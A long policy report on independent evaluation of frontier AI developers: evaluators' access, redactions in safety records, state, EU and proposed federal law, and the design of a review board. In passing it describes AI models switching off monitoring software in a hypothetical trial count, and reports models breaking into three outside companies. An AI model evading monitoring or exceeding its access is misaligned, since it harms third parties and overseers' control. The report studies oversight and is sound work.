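In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer host "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

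Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures. One was independent evaluation, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The other signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it did not specify how the reviews should be conducted.

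Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The signatories call for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

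Reuters reported in October that the private negotiations looked different from the public promises. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work, which could make staff less willing to speak openly.

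Anthropic responded that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

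Reuters' account and the companies' replies are largely compatible, because a company can give up its power to block a report and still remove the evidence from it. Another person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information the companies most want to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

Reuters also learned that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October, and a week later Anthropic announced a new agreement with METR. OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares Anthropic's three tiers of access with OpenAI's terms for Apollo. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the tiers, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms at length.

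| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Information for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | The evaluator, but Anthropic may redact; the evaluator may publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Similar to the second tier |
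| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, over four months | Apollo, but OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; Apollo may explain their effect |

Under the third tier, six METR employees have Anthropic laptops and office space. According to NDTV, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News instead lists these three categories as information that Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. The difference matters because METR can assess a redaction only if it has read the passage. Architecture may also be relevant to safety. One item on METR's checklist in the 2025 pilot was whether the model did unusually large amounts of computation between the words it produced, where nobody could read its reasoning, and the answer depends at least partly on architecture.

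An unusual rule in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from office rumours, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working inside the company.

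Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that they get much less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but OpenAI decides what each evaluator receives based on what the assessment needs.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR began two more reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report before the new agreement and published them after it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

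The other review, of the section on automated research, was part of a larger investigation that METR published on 5 November. METR had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the acceleration.

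METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table has the same weakness as an index of withheld material, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

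*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

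METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR criticised the wording because of a comparison that readers of the public version could not have made.

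Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that concerned METR.

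That is a serious argument for hiding research methods. It has no close parallel in the bridge case, because nobody would use the report to build more dangerous bridges. It is a weaker defence of the public wording about the size of the acceleration, because a competitor who learned that the estimate was close to two would not learn how Anthropic had achieved it.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had already explained in September why an evaluator's conclusion may not be enough. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, so an evaluator cannot check a developer's claims against an agreed standard. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot test the evaluator's judgment or use the evidence to develop better standards. An accountant's one-line opinion is useful because accountants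 broadly agree on what it means, but AI evaluators have no such agreement yet. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Who chooses the reviewer, and what happens after criticism?

Developers choose their own evaluators, as companies usually choose their financial auditors. METR depends less on its subjects for money than most auditors do, because it accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use substantial free access to the companies' models. METR's *Updates* reports that donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A developer therefore cannot threaten METR's income, but it can withdraw the access METR needs for this work.

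Critics also point to personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that if METR were held to the rules for financial auditors, it would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence against the suspicion that these ties determine its conclusions. They do not address Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

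The consulting firm Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Its AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic will pay for the work, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. That appears to be the kind of commercial relationship the open letter's signatories wanted to exclude.

Anthropic has often revised its reports in response to criticism. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. When Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6, METR removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues. METR still advises people to read its review of the original version, which gives a better idea of how well Anthropic argued its case before an outsider intervened.

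The May 2026 review was harsher. METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to update the public report.

These are mostly changes to documents, and it is harder to tell how often the reviews have changed what Anthropic does. In March, for example, METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. METR's review set no deadline for a reply, whereas the French rules on CADA's opinions do. After the November assessment, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's own analysis and on new safety measures. If a developer ignores such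 criticism, METR's main remedy is to publicize it, and in March Anthropic still had the right to veto METR's review.

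## What do AI laws and bills say about redacted safety records?

METR can read Anthropic's unredacted records only as long as Anthropic agrees. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety records, and the European Union has rules for many of the same companies. All of these laws let the developer remove passages before publishing, and none creates an independent body that a reader could appeal to. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached Congress in July 2026, would let a federal official review some of the redactions.

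### Three state laws and the EU's rules

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed the Act on 6 July 2026, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. The state laws define a frontier model in largely the same way, as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

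The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers the most capable general-purpose models. The detailed rules on safety records are in a code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | As in California | As in California | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
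| Must the developer explain? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | As in California | As in California | The code does not require it |
| How long must it keep the full text? | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years; for audit reports, 5 years after the model is withdrawn | 10 years |
| Who has a right to the full text? | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | The auditor, from 2028 | The EU's AI Office |
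| Who can challenge a redaction? | The attorney general, by suing | The attorney general, by suing | The attorney general, by suing | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Suppose a developer publishes a safety report that contains this sentence:

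> The model switched off its monitoring software in [redacted] of 200 trials.

The developer says that the redaction protects its cybersecurity. An account of how the model switched off the software might well help an attacker, but the number of trials probably would not. Under the state laws, the developer must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". In California and New York, nobody outside the company has to check the description or the reason against the missing number.

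The state laws also have no public interest test. A redaction must be necessary to protect one of the listed interests, but the developer need not weigh that interest against the public's reasons for wanting to know how often the model evades monitoring. The European Commission's test for online platforms' redactions includes a similar balancing step.

The three states penalise a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a report with an unjustified redaction is presumably not compliant. An attorney general who suspected an unjustified redaction would at first see only the label that every other reader sees, but could sue and ask the court to make the developer produce the hidden text. The duty to keep that text for five years is probably most useful in such a lawsuit, but Illinois's list of punishable failures does not expressly include destroying the text early.

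Earlier versions of two of these laws were stricter. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, would have let state officials read a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of that version with provisions modelled on California's. They also cut the maximum penalties, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) had shown to be higher than California's. California's bill originally required independent audits from 2030. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of this requirement among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

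### Who reads the unredacted audit in Illinois?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audits that California dropped. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance. The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act.

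The Act does not require the developer to give the state the unredacted audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials then ask for access to the report, they are entitled to it only "with redactions". *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, by the law firm McDermott, also describes the state's copy as redacted. One clause suggests that the two offices will have an unredacted version, because it exempts any they have from the state's freedom-of-information law.

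The exemption would matter if the state got the full report another way, perhaps through a lawsuit or from an employee. The Act bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a suspected violation to the state.

The auditor may be able to report a bad redaction as a breach of the Act. The audit covers compliance with the whole section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, which includes the rules on redactions. An auditor who read the redacted number and decided that it had no bearing on cybersecurity could therefore report a breach, provided that the breach was material. Neither of the other two state laws has this outside check on redactions.

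The check is still limited because the auditor cannot order the developer to restore the number, and the developer redacts the auditor's report before anyone else reads it. The developer may redact only on the grounds in the Act, but for that year at least, nobody checks how it applies them to the audit report.

Developers may also impose security rules on auditors, such as bans on taking notes or copying, and may require them to do all their reading on the premises. An auditor who cannot keep notes will struggle to tell whether a document has changed since the previous year. The Act grants access to "materials" but does not mention staff or computer systems. METR's voluntary reviews relied partly on interviews with employees, and an Illinois auditor might have to negotiate for such interviews.

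### Full access for the regulator in Europe

Under the EU's code of practice, developers give their safety frameworks and their reports on each model to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. They may redact these only where national security law requires it. For the public, developers publish only summaries, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from any developer of the most capable models, whether or not it signed the code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse to provide them.

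The Commission can therefore compare the number of trials with the reason for redacting it, which no American state official has a right to do, but it has no duty to rule on the redaction. A journalist could request the Commission's copy under the EU's access law and, if refused, complain to the European Ombudsman, who can read the document but can only recommend its release. The Commission would probably resist, since the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and the Commission refused a similar request for X's risk report under the Digital Services Act.

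### Two kinds of auditor in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two other members from each party. In September it was still with the two committees that received it the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

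The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and enforce some of them. The bill has two levels of outside review, which depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

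Every large developer would have to hire a third party for an annual compliance audit. The auditor would decide whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The auditor would get timely access to records, staff and systems as well as unredacted documents, which is broader access than in Illinois. But the developer could impose the same bans on note-taking and copying.

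Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the safety measures are good enough, while the compliance auditor would judge only whether the company did what it promised. The IVO would report at least every six months and assess the models that the developer uses internally as well as those it sells.

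The IVO's right of access is stronger than the compliance auditor's in several ways:

- The developer may impose only "reasonable" security rules, and must tailor them narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.
- The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. The bill requires the compliance auditor to describe the information it reviewed, but has no express rule about what it could not see.
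- The IVO must keep an unredacted copy of its report and the supporting materials for five years, so the developer's files are not the only ones.
- It can refer a developer that denies it access to the US attorney general, who can sue for up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

The duty to describe limits is valuable because it applies even if the developer had a good reason for the limit. If a developer let the IVO read the results of the 200 trials but not the transcripts, readers would learn that the IVO had not checked the count. METR and OpenAI agreed to a narrower version of this duty. But the developer edits the public copy and could try to redact the description of the limit too.

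The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This improves on the voluntary reviews, in which companies have usually been able to remove information before any government official read it.

The rules on the other documents are less consistent. One clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the compliance audit report, and another gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted copy on request. But a more general clause entitles the Under Secretary to an unredacted copy of any publication the developer has redacted. On its face, this clause covers the audit report too, which would make the other two redundant for the Under Secretary.

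| | Transparency report on a new model | Compliance audit | IVO's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have one? | All frontier developers | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Does the Under Secretary get the full text? | Yes | Probably, but the clauses conflict | Yes, directly from the IVO |
| Can an official ask for review of a redaction? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the bill exempt the full text from freedom-of-information requests? | Not in the section that requires it | Not in the section that requires it | Yes |

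The last row may be an oversight, but because of it the public might have a better way to challenge redactions in a transparency report than in an IVO's assessment, for which the bill provides a special review. If the Under Secretary held an unredacted transparency report, a reporter could request it under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The Commerce Department would probably cite that Act's ordinary exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The reporter could then sue, and a judge could read the report in camera.

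The bill's grounds for redaction are wider than those in the state laws, because they include the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Much of any safety report describes how the developer prevents risks, so a developer could use this ground to redact a great deal. For IVO assessments, it may do so only to the extent reasonably necessary, but the clause on transparency reports and compliance audits has no such limit.

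### Who could ask for a review?

Under section 5(j)(2), an official who determines that a redaction in a published IVO assessment is overbroad may ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction fits the permitted grounds, and may inspect the unredacted report in camera.

This shares several features with the review bodies in France and Japan, including a deadline, which is shorter than the time most of those bodies take. The inspection is optional, but the IVO will already have sent the Under Secretary the full report, so the Under Secretary could not plausibly claim to be unable to get it.

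Only the Under Secretary, the US attorney general, and the attorney general of any state that has opted in to receive reports can start a review. Journalists, researchers, rival companies and members of Congress cannot, though they could write to an attorney general, who would have no duty to reply. The bill lets the Under Secretary make rules on redaction procedures, which could but need not include a way for the public to submit objections.

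The IVO is also missing from the list, although it is the outsider best placed to object, because it knows exactly what the developer removed from its report and whether the passage mattered. It can at least refer any violation of the section to the attorneys general, who have the power to act, and an overbroad redaction should count as a violation. But the developer hires the IVO, so the IVO might choose not to refer a violation in order to keep the client.

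State attorneys general are more independent of the federal government, but they may have to object to redactions without having read the passages. One clause gives them the redacted version of each assessment. Another lets them opt in to receive the unredacted reports that IVOs send to the Under Secretary. If the first clause prevails, a state attorney general would have to rely on the developer's own explanation to determine that the missing number was wrongly withheld, as the reporter did with the bridge report.

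If the Under Secretary determines that a redaction is overbroad, the bill has him or her request a review and then conduct it. The bill does not expressly give the developer a chance to respond before the ruling, so fairness to the developer would depend on the rules the Under Secretary wrote.

A developer may leave material out of the public version by placing it in a confidential annex. The bill requires a description of "any redactions or omitted material", which distinguishes the two, but it provides for review only of redactions. A developer could therefore argue that a passage in the annex is not a redaction and so is not open to challenge.

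If an IVO finds that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The bill requires the developer to publish only the regular assessments, so the public might not learn of the change until the next assessment, up to six months later.

### Is the Under Secretary independent?

The Under Secretary would be independent of the developers, unlike a developer's own lawyers, but less independent of the government. The secretary of commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. In Japan, by contrast, the prime minister needs the consent of both houses of parliament to appoint or dismiss a member of the review board.

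The Under Secretary would also have a stake in some disputes, because the same official licenses the IVOs and writes the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If a redacted passage showed that a licensed IVO had missed a serious fault in an earlier assessment, publishing it would embarrass the official who had approved the IVO's methods, as well as the developer and the IVO. I would not expect this conflict of interest to affect most rulings, since a disputed redaction will usually concern only the developer. It is most likely to matter in the cases that attract the most public interest.

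### Would the ruling bind the developer?

Section 5(j)(2) requires the Under Secretary to decide whether a redaction is permissible. It does not order the developer to publish the redacted passage, set a date for doing so, or require the Under Secretary to publish the ruling or the reasons for it.

The ruling could still have considerable force because of two other clauses. Section 5(j)(1) requires the developer to publish the assessment with only the redactions that the bill permits, so a developer that redacts too much breaks subsection (j). Section 5(p) sets a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking subsection (j) and treats each day as a separate violation. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, may sue for the penalty and for an injunction ordering the developer to comply.

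If a developer kept the number of trials hidden for 100 days without justification, it could owe up to $100 million. The bill leaves unclear whether the days are counted from publication or from the ruling. If they are counted from publication, a developer would have good reason to be careful from the start, because it could owe a large sum before anyone objected. A court might consider that unfair to a developer that had made an honest mistake, and impose a much smaller penalty.

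The ruling therefore falls between a purely advisory opinion and an order. A developer that disagreed could do nothing and wait for a lawsuit, whereas a Canadian institution has to comply or go to court itself. If the developer were sued, the judge would decide whether the redaction was permissible, and the bill has no rule on how much weight to give the Under Secretary's view. I think most developers would comply if the ruling concerned a single number, but they might not if it concerned a training method worth more to them than the penalty.

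The bill provides no appeal against a ruling by the Under Secretary in the developer's favour, but it does not prevent an attorney general from suing the developer anyway. If a state attorney general sued and the US attorney general then sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

The drafters wrote a clearly binding decision into section 8, which lets the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the order must state its basis, the developer can have an expedited hearing and go to court, and a violation can bring penalties of up to $10 million a day. A dispute over a redaction needs less than this. A sentence requiring the developer to restore the passage within a set time, unless it went to court, would remove most of the doubt about whether a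 redaction decision is binding.

### What Anthropic proposed instead

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require independent evaluators to examine developers' models and practices. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

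Unlike IVOs, the evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, objected that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A self-certified evaluator might have the same legal access as an IVO but less reason to use it fully.

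Bullock thought the draft's rules on access to information were better than those in the FRONTIER Act, and liked that evaluators would work on a continuing basis. He added, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the access clause had problems under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. He was presumably concerned that an evaluator whom the law forces a company to admit may count as searching on the government's behalf. If so, a developer might raise the same objection to the FRONTIER Act's access rights.

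Public debate over the draft has mostly been about the power to block dangerous models and the effect on state laws. Anthropic's position on redactions is clearer in the policy framework on which it based the draft, where Anthropic (2026) proposed letting developers redact trade secrets, information whose release would materially compromise public safety, model security or national security, and anything the law requires them to withhold. Developers would have to note the nature of each redaction. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act also require them to justify it.

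The framework is stronger on who checks the redactions. An evaluator would read the unredacted risk report and then publish a review that covers "the appropriateness and materiality of any redactions". This closely resembles what METR did voluntarily in March 2026. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise publish its concerns. Its opinion would not bind the developer, and no official would rule on a dispute between them. The FRONTIER Act provides for an official to rule on disputes, but gives the evaluator no formal part in the review.

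Anthropic also proposed that the public version as a whole should let readers understand most of the reasoning behind the risk assessment and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the information. Neither the American laws nor the FRONTIER Act has a standard like this. A report would fail it if its redactions together misled readers, even if each one was defensible. METR found in November that Anthropic's own public report had understated the acceleration of its research, so the standard may be hard to meet.

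It is unclear how much of this the draft bill keeps, since Anthropic has described it as unfinished. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the framework that did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic planned to propose requirements for evaluators soon. Cimino also said the company was still considering how to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

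Under the draft, the government would particularly need unredacted evidence. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Mowshowitz pointed out that the government would probably be able to see inside the company only through an evaluator chosen by the developer. If the evidence stayed with the company, the department might know that an evaluator was alarmed but be unable to prove why in court.

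### What federal law would replace

Both federal proposals would override parts of the state laws. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but the company told lawmakers that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states still have an important role in setting standards for evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in similar areas, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

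If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act before 2028, Illinois could lose the most oversight of redactions, because its audits might never begin. The bill's own compliance audit would not fully replace them. It tests whether a developer has followed its safety framework, while the Illinois audit also tests whether the developer has obeyed the rules on redactions. Very large developers would instead face the Under Secretary's review. Smaller developers would have an auditor who could read every redacted passage but had no duty to judge whether the developer was right to remove it.

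## How could a review board for AI safety records be designed?

Today an outsider can read a developer's hidden passages only by invitation, and the FRONTIER Act would let only officials ask for a ruling on a redaction. The main published proposals do not include an independent board that could take an objection from any reader, inspect the passage and decide whether it should stay hidden. The design below is therefore this reference's own. It takes most of its procedure from the review bodies of France, Japan, Canada and Pennsylvania, and much of its approach to security from research on AI auditing. Where a choice comes from a published AI proposal, the text names its authors. The deadlines and the worked case are invented and untested.

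### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for outside access to AI companies. Auditors would use non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, because a good result for one product reveals little about a riskier model that the company uses only internally. The plan has four levels of assurance.

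| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system's outputs and some internal information about it | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, decision records and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
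| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, with several separate teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report among the earliest audits at the first level.

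To keep auditors independent, the plan would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, require auditors to disclose financial ties, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for a way to pay auditors that does not depend on the developer, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to inspect the auditors' work. Some of the plan's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from such a system. This is a reason to examine its recommendations about demand for audits more closely than its account of what auditors need to see.

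Under the plan, the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator would receive the full audit report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Disputes over redactions would go to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists. The plan's section on reporting does not include a test for the arbitrator to apply, a deadline, or a way for an ordinary reader to object.

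### Which records, and whose objections?

The narrowest remit would cover only marked redactions in the safety records that a law requires developers to publish. Each case would have clear limits, and the state laws already require developers to keep the full text. But METR found that Anthropic had left important evidence out of one report altogether, so there was no redaction to dispute. The widest remit would let anyone request any safety record, as access laws allow for government files. That would cover the omitted evidence, but it would also expose a private company to requests for years of research notes and emails.

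As a middle course, the board could review every published safety record and any document that the record relies on as evidence. If a report cites a staff survey, the board could examine the survey. A developer could not then keep a damaging table from review by moving it into a confidential annex.

Limiting objections to officials, as the FRONTIER Act does, keeps the caseload small, but it leaves a redaction unexamined if no official has the time or the wish to pursue it. Japan lets anyone request a record and appeal a refusal. If the board took objections from anyone, a rival that objected in order to find secrets would learn nothing until the board had ruled, and then only what every other reader learned. The board could hear repetitive objections together.

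The board could also review every redaction without waiting for an objection, as the European Food Safety Authority does with confidentiality claims. The workload might be manageable. If six developers each published four reports a year, with twelve redactions in each report, the board would review 288 passages a year, less than a fifth of the number of reports that Japan's board issues annually. But experts would spend much of their time on passages that nobody wanted to read. It would probably be enough for the board to review the redactions that someone objects to, plus a few others chosen at random from each report. Anyone could object, including an evaluator who has read the full text.

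### How would the board learn that a record exists?

Each time a developer published a report, it would also file an index of every redacted passage and every supporting document it had withheld. A senior officer would sign the index and face a penalty for knowingly leaving something out. To test whether a company has disclosed everything, Brundage and colleagues suggest randomly sampling its logs, comparing its public and private documents, and accounting for its computing power, which could reveal a large training run that the company had not mentioned.

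They also recommend protected channels for employees. A dispute at OpenAI shows why the protection would have to be explicit. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over their communication with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who can lawfully be dismissed for mishandling confidential files will hesitate to tell a board about those files. The law would need to state that telling the board is never a breach of confidentiality.

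An index compiled honestly can still be incomplete, because a company may not know what has happened on its own systems. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed at the time, so before the search there was no incident report for an index to list. A review board can deal with records that a company conceals, but detecting incidents the company doesn't know about requires monitoring.

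### Reading the record on site

Pennsylvania's agencies deliver sealed records to the reviewers. If AI developers did the same, the board would hold every leading developer's secrets in one building, an attractive target for thieves and foreign intelligence services. Reviewers could avoid this by reading the records on each developer's premises. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards that other industries already use, including document review rooms, escorts, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and logs of which files a visitor opened.

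The disadvantage is that the developer controls the room. It could note which pages the reviewers return to, or show them an altered file. To guard against alteration, the developer could give the board a digital fingerprint of each unredacted record on the day of publication. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a word. The reviewers could check the file against the code without storing the text. They would also need a private room and a right to take notes, which Illinois lets developers deny to auditors. The notes could stay in a safe that only the board can open.

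A panel might consist of a lawyer with experience of access disputes, an AI researcher and a security specialist, with a biologist or another expert on call. Japan's smaller panels of generalists are easier to recruit and have fewer ties to industry, but generalists would have to rely on the developer's account of what is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. A review board could use the same compromise and let a former employee explain a passage without voting on it.

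### The test, the reasons and the appeal

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives two general grounds for redaction. It says the company removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text if the public benefit did not justify revealing it. Only the commercial ground includes a balancing test.

That is a sensible distinction at the extremes. No amount of public interest would justify printing instructions for a weapon. But most safety information is much less dangerous than that, and a developer could describe almost any weakness in its defences as useful to someone. The board could ask the same questions about each passage:

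1. Would publication cause a specific harm that the law recognises, given what people can already find out?
2. Could a shorter redaction or a summary prevent the harm?
3. If not, does the public's need for the information outweigh the harm?

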